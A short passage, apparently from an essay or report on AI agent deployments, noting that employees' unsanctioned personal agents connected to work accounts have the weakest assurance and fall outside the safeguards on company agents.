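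Unsanctioned use has the weakest assurance of any row in the table, and neither side of this argument accounts for it. An employee who connects a personal agent to a work account supervises it about as well as a household would, and the safeguards on the company's official agents won't cover it.
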